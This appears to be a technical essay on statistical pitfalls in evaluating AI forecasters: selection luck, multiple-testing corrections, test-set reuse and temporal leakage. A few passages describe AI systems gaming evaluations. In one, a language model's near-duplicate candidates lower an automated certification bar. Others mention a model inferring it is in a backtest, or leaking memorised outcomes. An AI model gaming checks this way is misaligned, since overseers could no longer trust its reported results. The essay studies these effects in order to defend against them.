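expected real lead = measured lead × skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance)

The share here is 0.000100 / 0.0002125, or 0.47, so the expected real lead is about 0.017. If the average variant scores 0.180, the winner appears to score 0.143 but should score about 0.163 on new questions. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the average.

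The winning variant's lead now comes from both skill and luck. Luck contributes about 0.02, less than the 0.027 it would if all the variants were equally good, because a variant with real skill needs less luck to win. The ratio of measured to real lead is close to the factor of two that Rej and colleagues found, but that is mostly a coincidence. The ratio could be much higher or lower with different noise or a different spread of skill.

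The shrinkage formula does not include the number of variants, so the share of the winner's lead expected to be real would stay at 47% with 1,000 variants instead of 100. The measured lead would grow from 0.037 to 0.047 and the expected real lead from 0.017 to 0.022, so trying more variants still improves the system, though slowly. Using more questions increases the share that is real. With 5,700 questions instead of 200, the winner of the 100 variants would have a measured lead of only 0.026, but about 0.025 of that would be real, so it would be better than the winner on 200 questions despite its smaller measured lead.

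Shrinkage can also change which variant a developer should choose if she tested some on more questions than others. Suppose one variant beats the average by 0.030 on 50 questions and another beats it by 0.022 on 800. The noise is 0.021 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so their expected real leads are about 0.005 and 0.017, and the second is the better choice. When all variants are tested on the same number of questions and have the same noise, shrinkage lowers the lead the developer should expect but doesn't change the ranking.

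### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who estimates the value of several options, takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is K(3), but the chosen option is worth zero.

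The curse weakens as the options become more different, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values are one noise unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the published 0.22, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. At two units, the chance of picking the best option rises to 92%, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, so people who usually choose correctly still expect too much on average.

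Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which treats each estimate as noisy and combines it with a prior estimate. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing a paper with the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's. Hardly anyone has cited it.

The remedy depends on a good estimate of how much skill varies. If the developer in the example thought the spread was 0.020 when it was 0.010, she would expect a real lead of 0.029 instead of 0.017. If she thought it was 0.005, she would expect 0.007. She can estimate the spread by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of all the measured scores. With 100 variants, her estimate will typically fall between 0.008 and 0.011. With ten, it could easily fall anywhere from zero to 0.014, so she would hardly know whether her variants differed in skill at all. An outsider who sees only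 the winner's score can't estimate the spread.

A single spread may also describe the variants badly. If 99 are rewordings of one prompt and the last has a new search tool, a lead for the variant with the tool is more likely to be real than a lead for a rewording, but the formula shrinks both equally. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) handles a similar problem in experiments by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor alongside a common one. But a developer who is fond of her new tool could use this flexibility to exempt the tool's results from a correction they need.

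AI safety researchers know the same effect as regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the regressional form, the measure equals the thing people want plus noise, so picking the highest value also selects for noise, even if nobody cheats and the measure is right on average. Goodhart's law draws attention to the choice itself rather than to the disappointment that follows, which the curse describes. In the example, the truly best of the 100 variants is about 0.025 better than average, but the top scorer is expected to be only 0.017 better and is probably a different variant. The web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* makes the same point about basketball players, that the tallest is not the best, though the best are certainly taller than average.

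These calculations cannot detect shortcuts, because they count a lead that comes from copying market prices as real. Testing on more questions would only make the developer more confident in that lead.

### Similar variants

So far we have assumed that the variants' luck is independent, which is unrealistic when they answer the same questions. If a surprising election result hurts one variant, it will probably hurt most of the others. Two versions of a prompt that differ by one sentence may give nearly the same forecast on every question.

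Suppose the noise in any two variants' scores has a correlation of r, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each score's noise then has a part that all variants share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so only the separate part can affect which variant wins. The standard deviation of that part is √(1 − r) times that of the total noise. The expected luck of the best-scoring variant is therefore √(1 − r) × K(N) × noise.

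The effective number of variants is the number of independent variants whose best score would gain as much from luck. Many people would calculate it with a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of variants and r is the average correlation between pairs. For 100 equally good variants and 200 questions, the formula gives a very different answer from the definition.

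| Correlation r | Expected luck | Effective number by luck | Kish's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 49 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 3 | 1.1 |

Kish's formula measures the precision of an average. If 100 measurements have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as precise as that of two independent measurements, because the shared error never averages out. But the largest of the 100 can still be well above the rest. Someone who used Kish's count of 2 as K would expect luck of 0.006, less than a third of the true 0.019, and would then mistake a lucky variant for a real improvement.

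Ignoring the similarity between strategies leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating luck. Alur and colleagues compared at least 15 settings on 498 questions, and their statistical correction improved the plain average by 0.0064. If the settings were independent and the noise per question were 0.15, luck alone would make the best of 15 look about 0.012 better, so the whole improvement could be a fluke. But the settings process much the same forecasts, so their luck is probably very similar. If the correlation is 0.95, which is only a guess, the expected gain from luck drops to 0.0026, and more than half the improvement could be real.

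Shared luck even makes it easier to choose well. In the example with a skill spread of 0.010, a correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance of the noise that matters for the comparison. The winner's measured lead would fall from 0.037 to 0.031, while its expected real lead would rise from 0.017 to 0.020. This is a good reason to test all variants on the same questions, although doing so doesn't help much if the variants are so alike that their skill hardly differs.

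An average correlation can also hide how the variants are grouped. Suppose a developer has 100 independent variants and adds 100 copies of a mediocre one. The average correlation rises from 0 to about 0.25, and Kish's count falls from 100 to about 4. The best variant is still the luckiest of 100 independent ones, so its expected luck hasn't changed. Gençay (2026) warns in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that if an automated search had to beat a threshold based on the effective number, it could lower the threshold by producing near-duplicates.

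Gençay therefore uses the full count during a search and calculates effective numbers only afterwards, which turn out to be far smaller than the full count. Because K grows so slowly, counting some copies as separate variants raises the estimate of luck only slightly. In the example with the copies, K would be 2.75 for 200 variants instead of 2.51 for 100, so the estimate would be less than a tenth too high.

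A reader who has every variant's score on every question mostly doesn't need to choose an effective number. She can subtract the variants' average score on each question, which removes most of the luck they share, then measure the remaining noise per question and multiply it by K(N)/√(number of questions). With a correlation of 0.5, the noise per question falls from 0.15 to about 0.106, so the expected luck for 100 variants on 200 questions is 0.019, the same as in the table.

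## Correcting a result for the number tried

With 100 equally good variants, the winner's luck exceeds its expected value about 45% of the time, so a lead slightly larger than that value is very weak evidence that the winner is better. A developer needs to know how often luck alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one she found.

The best starting point is a table with a row for each question and a column for each variant, where each cell holds the squared gap between the variant's forecast and the outcome. She also needs a benchmark, such as the market price or the version she started with, chosen before she sees the scores. She then subtracts each variant's squared gap from the benchmark's on the same question. Suppose the benchmark gave an event 60% and a variant gave it 80%. If the event happens, the cell becomes 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12. If it doesn't, the cell becomes 0.36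 − 0.64, or −0.28. Each column's average is how much that variant improves on the benchmark's Brier score.

Several of the corrections below come from finance, where each row of the table is a day and each cell is a return. Higher numbers are better in both the finance table and the forecast table, so the methods need little adjustment for forecasts.

### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the winner's p-value by the number of variants tried. The p-value is the chance that a variant no better than the benchmark would do at least as well as the winner.

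Suppose the best of 100 variants beats the benchmark by an average of 0.025 on 200 independent questions, and its leads on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error of the average lead is 0.12/√200, or 0.0085, so the lead is 2.9 standard errors. A single variant no better than the benchmark would do at least that well with probability 0.0016. Multiplying by the 100 variants tried gives a corrected value of 0.16, well above the usual limit of 0.05. With only 20 variants, the corrected value would have been 0.03, which is below the limit.

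The correction is valid however similar the variants are, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances. But the correction is much too strict when the variants are near copies.

She can also turn the corrected p-value back into a lead. A value of 0.16 corresponds to a lead of one noise unit, or 0.0085, so the correction removes two-thirds of the original 0.025. If the lead had been 0.042, five times the noise, the correction would have removed only a fifth. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier research on investment returns, where strong results need a small reduction and weak ones a large reduction. Halving every backtest result, the common rule of thumb in the industry, therefore reduces the best results too much and the doubtful ones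 too little.

Sometimes a developer wants a shortlist rather than a single winner. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the share of useless variants she should expect on the list. She sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. She finds the last p-value within its limit and keeps that variant and all those before it. Suppose five of ten variants have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. She keeps the first four, because the fifth exceeds its limit of 0.025 and the rest exceed theirs. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first two.

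The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, or if the variants tend to be lucky on the same questions, as versions of one system usually are. The list is good enough for deciding which variants to test again on new questions, but it is a poor basis for advertising the top variant, because the guarantee applies to the list as a whole and not to each variant.

### White's Reality Check and Hansen's refinement

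With the full table, a developer can measure how similar her variants are instead of assuming the worst. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, does this by resampling the data. For forecasts, the steps are:

1. Average each column of differences and note the largest average, which is the winner's lead.
2. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 in the table, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every variant.
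3. Average each column over the draw and subtract that column's original average. This removes any real advantage and leaves only luck.
4. Record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of recorded results that exceed the winner's lead.

Nearly identical variants rise and fall together in every draw, so they hardly raise the largest result. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate an effective number of variants.

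White's own example uses squared errors, as the Brier score does, so the test applies to forecasts unchanged. He tried to predict daily returns of the S&P 500 share index over 758 days with 3,654 models, each using three of 29 indicators taken from past prices, and compared them with a constant prediction. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when he treated it as the only one tried. When he took the whole search into account, the p-value was 0.367, meaning that luck alone would produce a winner that good in more than a third of such searches.

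The developer has to draw related rows together. White draws runs of consecutive days because neighbouring days may be related. For forecasts, it makes more sense to draw whole groups of questions that depend on the same event, such as all those about one election. The method is only approximate when the table covers few separate events.

She can run the test while she is still searching. She saves the random draws, the best lead so far and the 1,000 recorded results, and updates them with each new variant. White points out that researchers in different places can extend one another's searches without knowing which models the others tried.

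A weakness of the test is that adding poor and irrelevant variants makes it harder for a good one to pass, as the software firm nm.dev notes in its blog post *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011). White treats every variant as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so even a hopeless one can produce some of the largest results in step 4.

In 2005 the economist Peter Hansen proposed a refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, which divides each variant's average by that variant's own noise. The *AFE Week 4 handout*, a set of course notes, explains that a bad but erratic model can otherwise mask a good and steady one. Suppose a steady variant beats the benchmark by 0.03 with noise of 0.01, while an erratic one is no better than the benchmark and has noise of 0.04. In White's test, the erratic variant alone exceeds 0.03 in about 23% of the draws, so the steady variant fails.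 In Hansen's test, the steady variant's lead becomes three noise units, which each variant exceeds in only about 0.1% of draws. Hansen's test also stops treating variants that are clearly worse than the benchmark as if they equalled it.

Forecasters should generally prefer Hansen's version. Most searches include a few variants that give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and their differences from the benchmark are much noisier than those of cautious variants.

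### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio corrects a strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by the variability of its returns) for the number of strategies tried. Calculating it requires the best-performing strategy's returns, the number of strategies tried and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, but not the full table of every strategy's returns.

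Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, gives an example. The language model GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large American shares, using data from 2017 to 2021. Gençay recorded 102 trials in all, counting the reference strategies, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. Given the spread of the ratios, he expected the luckiest of 102 to reach 1.21. The excess is 0.48. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has noise of about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the excess is about 1.07 noise units, which corresponds to a probability of 86% on the bell curve. This is the deflated Sharpe ratio, and it falls short of the usual requirement of 95%. (The full formula also adjusts the noise for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses, which hardly matter here.)

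The 95% requirement is stricter than it looks, because the best of 100 useless, independent strategies would pass in only about 0.2% of searches. To pass, it would have to beat the average best score from luck by 1.64 noise units. The Bonferroni correction is more lenient and would pass the strategy in the example, with a corrected p-value of about 0.008. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the shares. The stricter method therefore gave the better answer in this case, but one case can't show that it usually does.

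To apply the method to forecasts, the developer replaces the Sharpe ratio with the winner's lead over the benchmark. In the earlier example with 100 variants, the lead was 0.025 and the noise was 0.0085, so the lead expected from luck alone is 2.51 × 0.0085, or 0.021. The actual lead exceeds this by about 0.004, which is less than half the noise and corresponds to 67%. Averages over 200 questions are usually close enough to a bell curve for this method to work. Resampling is safer if the winner is very overconfident, because a few disastrous answers can dominate its score. Gençay argues that the same kind of correction should work outside finance, but he has not tested it there.

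If the developer committed to one system in advance, there is no expected luck to subtract, so a much smaller lead will pass.

A good deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't guarantee future profits. In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) tested a grade their company sells, which combines the ratio with four other checks. In simulated markets, the grade ranked a strategy with a real advantage above a lucky one 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. In a pre-registered test on real markets, the grade showed no significant relationship with later results. The researchers say few of those strategies had any advantage left to find, which may explain the failure.

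### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, compare the variants with one another instead of with a benchmark. They measure how often the variant that wins on one half of the data does badly on the other half:

1. Divide the rows of the table into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Pick half of the blocks and find the variant with the best score on them.
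3. Rank that variant among all the variants on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of picking half of the blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median. An invented example with three variants and four blocks shows the calculation. The numbers are Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Variant | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
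|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

There are six ways to pick two of the four blocks. If A and B are picked, variant 1 wins but comes last on C and D. If C and D are picked, variant 3 wins but comes last on A and B. In the other four cases, variant 1 wins on both halves. The winner therefore ranks below the median on the other half in two cases out of six, or 33%. A real calculation needs more blocks and many more variants, because a rank among three gives little information. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 ways to pick half of them.

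The method works with any score the developer can calculate on part of the rows, including the Brier score, and doesn't assume a bell curve. She should order the questions by date and keep those about the same event in one block. Otherwise a variant that guessed one election correctly would benefit in both halves, and the result would look too good.

If all the variants are equally good, the one that performs best in one half of the data is as likely to finish below the median in the other half as above it, so the probability of overfitting should be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on random prices and found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and a 55% probability of overfitting. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the probability fell to 13%. In another simulation, useless strategies produced a probability of nearly 100%,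 but only because the researchers had forced each strategy to average exactly zero over the whole period, so any strategy that did well in one half had to do badly in the other.

A high probability of overfitting can be harmless if all the variants are excellent and nearly equal. The winner will then often rank below the median, but the developer loses almost nothing by choosing it. A low probability can also be misleading. In Gençay's search it was only 1%, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio later collapsed. The winner lost nearly all its profit but still ranked high because most of the other candidates lost money. A developer can produce a misleadingly low probability by adding variants that were bound to fail to the table, or hide overfitting by leaving out variants she tried.

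When a program does the searching, it is unclear which results belong in the table. Bailey and colleagues would include only the final result of each guided search. Someone who ran one search would then have only one column and couldn't use the method. Gençay instead includes every candidate. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing a strategy for its low probability of overfitting, since doing so would overfit the measure itself.

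### Letting an automated search correct itself

All these corrections are applied after the search, but in a second preprint Gençay built one into the search itself. After each candidate, his program updated a threshold by multiplying the spread of the Sharpe ratios so far by K(N). It could accept only strategies whose Sharpe ratios exceeded the threshold, and the best one had to exceed it again at the end. If none did, the program reported that it could not certify any strategy.

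Gençay fixed the protocol before running the 53 searches, which used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most searches tried about 100 candidates. All 16 ordinary searches, which did not use the bar, ended with a reported strategy. The other 37 used the bar, with several versions of the stopping rule and the feedback to the model, and 36 of them ended without a reported strategy.

He then measured every selected strategy on later data, including those the program had not certified. All the 95% confidence intervals for the Sharpe ratio included zero. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. So the correction stopped the program from presenting unproven strategies as discoveries, but it didn't help the program find better ones.

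The intervals typically extended about 0.9 either side of the estimate, so they can't rule out moderately good strategies. Gençay also never planted a strategy that really worked, so nobody knows how many of those the bar would reject. The bar equals the result expected from luck alone, with no safety margin, so useless, independent strategies with an average ratio of zero would clear it in nearly half of all searches. It probably rejected far more than half here because many candidates were near copies of each other. By one measure, 100 candidates contained only 6 to 8 independent series of returns, while Kish's formula gives 10 to 32.

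One version of the program stopped once the bar had stayed at or above the best ratio for three candidates in a row. It stopped after eight or nine candidates and spent about $0.10 instead of $1.80. This rule saves money when there is no good strategy to find, but it would miss a good strategy that was twentieth in the sequence.

Near copies can also distort the correction. Suppose a search has tried 100 strategies and adds one whose Sharpe ratio is exactly average. The larger number tried raises K(N) by about 0.1%, but the standard deviation of the ratios falls by 0.5%, so the bar drops by about 0.4%. After 30 such additions the bar is about 9% lower, and a strategy that failed earlier may pass without any new evidence about it.

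Gençay tested this by inserting 30 mediocre near copies into recorded searches, and the bar fell by a median of 0.18. He tried two defences:

- **A minimum spread:** he set it from earlier searches, so that copies could lower the bar only so far. The median fall was 0.05.
- **A bar that can never fall:** the copies had no effect on it. The drawback is that one unusual batch of candidates can leave the bar too high for the rest of the search.

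A language model can exploit the weakness without understanding it. In Gençay's searches, 69% of GPT-4.1's candidates were near copies when he showed it the bar, 65% when he hid it, and 64% when the bar couldn't fall. He ran only three searches under each condition, so these differences may be noise.

Developers of forecasting systems can avoid the problem by measuring noise across questions instead of across variants. Adding a hundred rewordings of a mediocre prompt doesn't change how much the winner's lead varies from one question to the next. White's test also avoids the problem. Each new variant can only raise the largest result in a draw or leave it unchanged, so adding copies can never make an earlier winner look more significant.

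None of these methods detects leakage, the use of information from the future. In his first study, Gençay planted a strategy that used each share's next-day return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. He says it also passed the test for backtest overfitting, though he gives no figure. These results are expected because the strategy's success wasn't luck, so leakage needs separate checks.

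### Using the same test set again and again

Bonferroni and White's test work best when the developer can list her variants. In practice she often looks at a score, changes something and tests again, so each variant depends on earlier scores. Such adaptive reuse of the test data can inflate the final score much more than picking the best variant from a fixed list.

If a developer generates 200 sets of random answers to a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, the luckiest set should get about 60% right. She can do better if she learns the score of every set, even without seeing any correct answers. She reverses all the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 200 sets on each question. The combined answers will be right on about 79% of the test questions, but on only 50% of new ones.

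*The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence for contests. The organiser reveals a new score, rounded, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by at least a set step. With a step of 0.005, someone whose best Brier score is 0.180 sees no new score for a variant that scores 0.178. She therefore can't collect the many small hints that the majority vote depends on.

In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a more general method. The developer scores each variant on her training data, and a program compares that score with the variant's score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score, so she learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program can return only a limited number of these noisy scores before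 she needs new data. The method suits large data sets. With 200 forecasting questions, the noise it has to add could easily hide the differences she wants to measure.

Neither method stops a developer from testing privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models are equally good and the company keeps only the best score, that score will be about two standard deviations of the noise too high. This is ordinary selection, and knowing the number of variants is enough to correct for it.

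Two studies from 2019 found less overfitting from repeated use of popular test sets than the theory had led many researchers to expect. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a long-used image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their public scores repeatedly, while the final scores came from data used only once. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

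These results are reassuring about big test sets. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a model that gets 75% right has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score about 0.6 points too high, which is small compared with years of real progress. Many of the models also made similar mistakes, so the chance differences between their scores were smaller than if they had been independent.

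Forecasting test sets are far smaller. On 200 questions, the luckiest of 1,000 independent variants would look about 0.034 better than it is. The four language models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested differed by only 0.019 from best to worst. The findings from ImageNet and Kaggle therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who has tuned a forecaster on a few hundred questions.

Automated search makes the problem worse because it tries so many candidates, each guided by earlier scores. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Edan Toledo and colleagues (2025) had agents search for solutions to Kaggle tasks. The agents picked their final answers by scores on validation data. If they had picked by the hidden test scores, their medal rate would have been roughly 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since choosing by the test scores would also have benefited from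 luck. The gap still suggests that the agents often found a better solution than the one they submitted.

Developers of forecasting systems have an advantage over people who work on images because new questions arise every week. A developer who has used a test set many times can run her current winner and her original benchmark on a few hundred fresh questions. She should compare the winner's lead on the two sets rather than the raw scores, because the new questions may be harder or easier. If the winner led by 0.030 on the old questions and leads by 0.012 on the new ones, her best guess is that more than half of the old lead came from selection. But if the noise in the new lead is 0.0085, she would need several hundred more questions to be reasonably sure that any of the lead is real.

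## Checking whether a backtest saw the future

A few hundred fresh questions will expose a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from leakage if they are also past questions and the developer uses the same leaky search tool. The system will find the answers to those questions too, so its lead will repeat. Corrections for luck miss leakage for the same reason, which is why the strategy to which Gençay gave next-day returns passed them.

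Selection makes leakage more likely to reach the published result. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good variants on 200 questions, and one of them has a search tool that reveals the answer to 10% of the questions. If that variant's true Brier score is 0.180, it will score about 0.162, because it makes no error on those questions. The leak raises its chance of getting the best score from 5% to about 45%, and the developer may never learn why it won. Using more questions reduces the effect of luck but makes the leaky variant more likely to win. With 5,700 questions, it would win practically every time.

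### Questions that give away the answer

A developer running a backtest in 2025 might include a reasonable question from 2021, such as whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because she knows the answer. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that realises it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

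In a question set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a set from 2025, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024. People who answered the same questions at the time did not have that information, so comparing their accuracy with an AI's favours the AI.

Questions that a program writes from news reports after the event have a different fault: they can be so specific that they hint at the answer. One is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand, so a system that has information about where the questions come from can safely lean towards yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific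 in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. The weak classifiers that did so well on the set's yes-or-no questions also got up to 80% right on questions with four options, compared with 25% for guessing. They got only 55% right on questions that people had written for Metaculus and 59% on those written for Manifold, a play-money market.

A developer can avoid the first fault by keeping only questions that could have resolved either way by the day of the backtest. The second is harder to avoid because she has to choose events without looking at what happened.

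### Search results from after the forecast date

Most developers tell the search tool to return only pages dated before the forecast. Paleka and colleagues tested this by searching for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. A search limited to January to September returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and an old article may show current headlines in its sidebar.

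Wang and colleagues have since measured how much later information gets past a date limit on searches. In FABench, the benchmark behind their 287 questions, a language model reviewed 302,561 pages that Google returned with such a limit and withheld 16.0% of them because they disclosed later information. A developer who relies on the date limit alone can therefore expect about one page in six to contain later information, though most of those pages won't contain the answer.

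Search results limited to old pages can still reveal later events through their ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages published before 2020, the top results were about American politics. The date had no special link with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021, but the search engine ranks old pages with a current algorithm. Screening pages one at a time can't fix this, because each page was published before the cutoff.

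Numerical data can leak later information into a backtest, just as text can. The corrected hospital figures that made Google's ERA look better are one example. Paleka and colleagues give another from finance. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A strategy that backtests well on the revised figures would be using information about the scandal before it became public.

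### What the model already knows

A model's training data may also include the outcome. Developers usually guard against this by asking only about events after the model's stated cutoff, but companies publish that date to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer was that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't confirm that this is leakage, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the exact day could have been a guess.

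The scaffold can supply later facts even if the model didn't learn them in training. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's training had ended in November 2024. Developers can also expose a model to later outcomes by training it on past questions out of chronological order. For example, a model that has already learned who won an election can easily answer questions about the primaries.

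A model's release date is a safer starting point for test questions than its training cutoff, provided nobody updates its instructions afterwards. But a new model then has very few questions with known answers, and nearly all of them look only a few weeks ahead.

### Copying the crowd

Copying a human forecast is not temporal leakage, because the forecast already existed on the date the backtest simulates. There are often many human forecasts to copy. For example, people on Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many explained their reasons.

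Unlike a leak, the shortcut of relying on the market price still works in a live test. Wang and colleagues report that, in tests by AIA Forecaster's developers, giving the market price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between it and a model with search.

Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it. A system that copies the crowd then scores zero. This is stricter than blocking market websites and easier to check, but it can't be used for questions that no crowd has forecast.

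### Measuring the leak and adjusting the score

The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier questions, people suspect leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, with a Brier score improvement over the crowd that was 0.044 to 0.061 larger. They had fresher knowledge for events soon after the cutoff, which is a legitimate advantage. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same few months, the differences almost vanished.

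They also prove that scores and dates alone put hardly any limit on the size of a leak. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its honest score could in principle be anything from 0.15 to 1. More questions don't narrow this range. An auditor needs some outside reference, and the paper offers two that can measure a leak:

- The cutoff itself. Honest ability should change gradually from month to month, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there points to leakage. The size of the drop estimates the leak near that date only.
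- A second model that is too old to know any of the outcomes. Its before-and-after gap shows how much freshness alone is worth, and the auditor subtracts it from the suspect's gap. This works only if the two models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate.

A third method is to ask the same question in several wordings. This can detect partial memory but not measure it, and it failed a calibration check on real data.

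Even a vague memory helps a lot. Suppose a model would honestly give 30% to an event that then happens, for a squared gap of 0.49. If it half remembers the outcome and moves halfway to certainty, it says 65% and the gap falls to 0.12, a quarter of what it was. In general, if the honest gap is b and the model moves a share w of the way to the truth, it gains

leak = b × w × (2 − w).

So the gain is largest on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the correct answer.

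#### Testing the method on a planted leak

To test whether the methods work, Zhang and Stadie planted a leak of known size. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with news-style articles about past forecasting questions. The articles for one copy stated the outcomes, while the other copy was trained on the same articles with the outcomes removed. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles.

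On questions with no articles, the two copies did equally well. One article improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains well but overstated those on the hardest questions. Leakage therefore most easily produces surprising forecasts that prove right, which are also the forecasts a company is most likely to advertise.

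The cutoff method detected the planted leak at the right date. The model copy given the outcomes showed a drop of 0.052 there, compared with 0.012 for the other copy, and the method detected no leak at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. But the true average gain from the leak was 0.024, so the method overstated it by a factor of about two. Much of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were no, which shifted the model's forecasts towards no on all questions. This shift reduced its accuracy very little on the earlier questions but considerably on the later ones.

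#### Results for commercial models

Zhang and Stadie then tested four leading models at their own cutoffs, using newer models for comparison, and found no significant drop. This offers limited reassurance, because the tests could reliably detect only leaks of 0.053 to 0.111 or more. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster beat the human superforecasters by 0.0034, and the tests would probably have missed a leak ten times that size.

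In a second test, the researchers compared scores before and after July 2025, using GPT-5 as a reference model because it was too old to know the outcomes. GPT-5's gap was about 0.04, and they subtracted it from every other model's gap. This reduced the gap for Qwen3.5-35B from 0.060 to 0.020 (95% interval −0.063 to 0.074) and the gap for MiniMax-M3 from 0.039 to zero. None of the five models still had a significant positive gap, but two had significant negative gaps, which suggests that GPT-5 was an imperfect match and the adjustment subtracted too much. When the researchers used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reference, the adjusted gap for Qwen3.5-35B was 0.055, so a poorly chosen reference could have made the model wrongly appear to know the outcomes.

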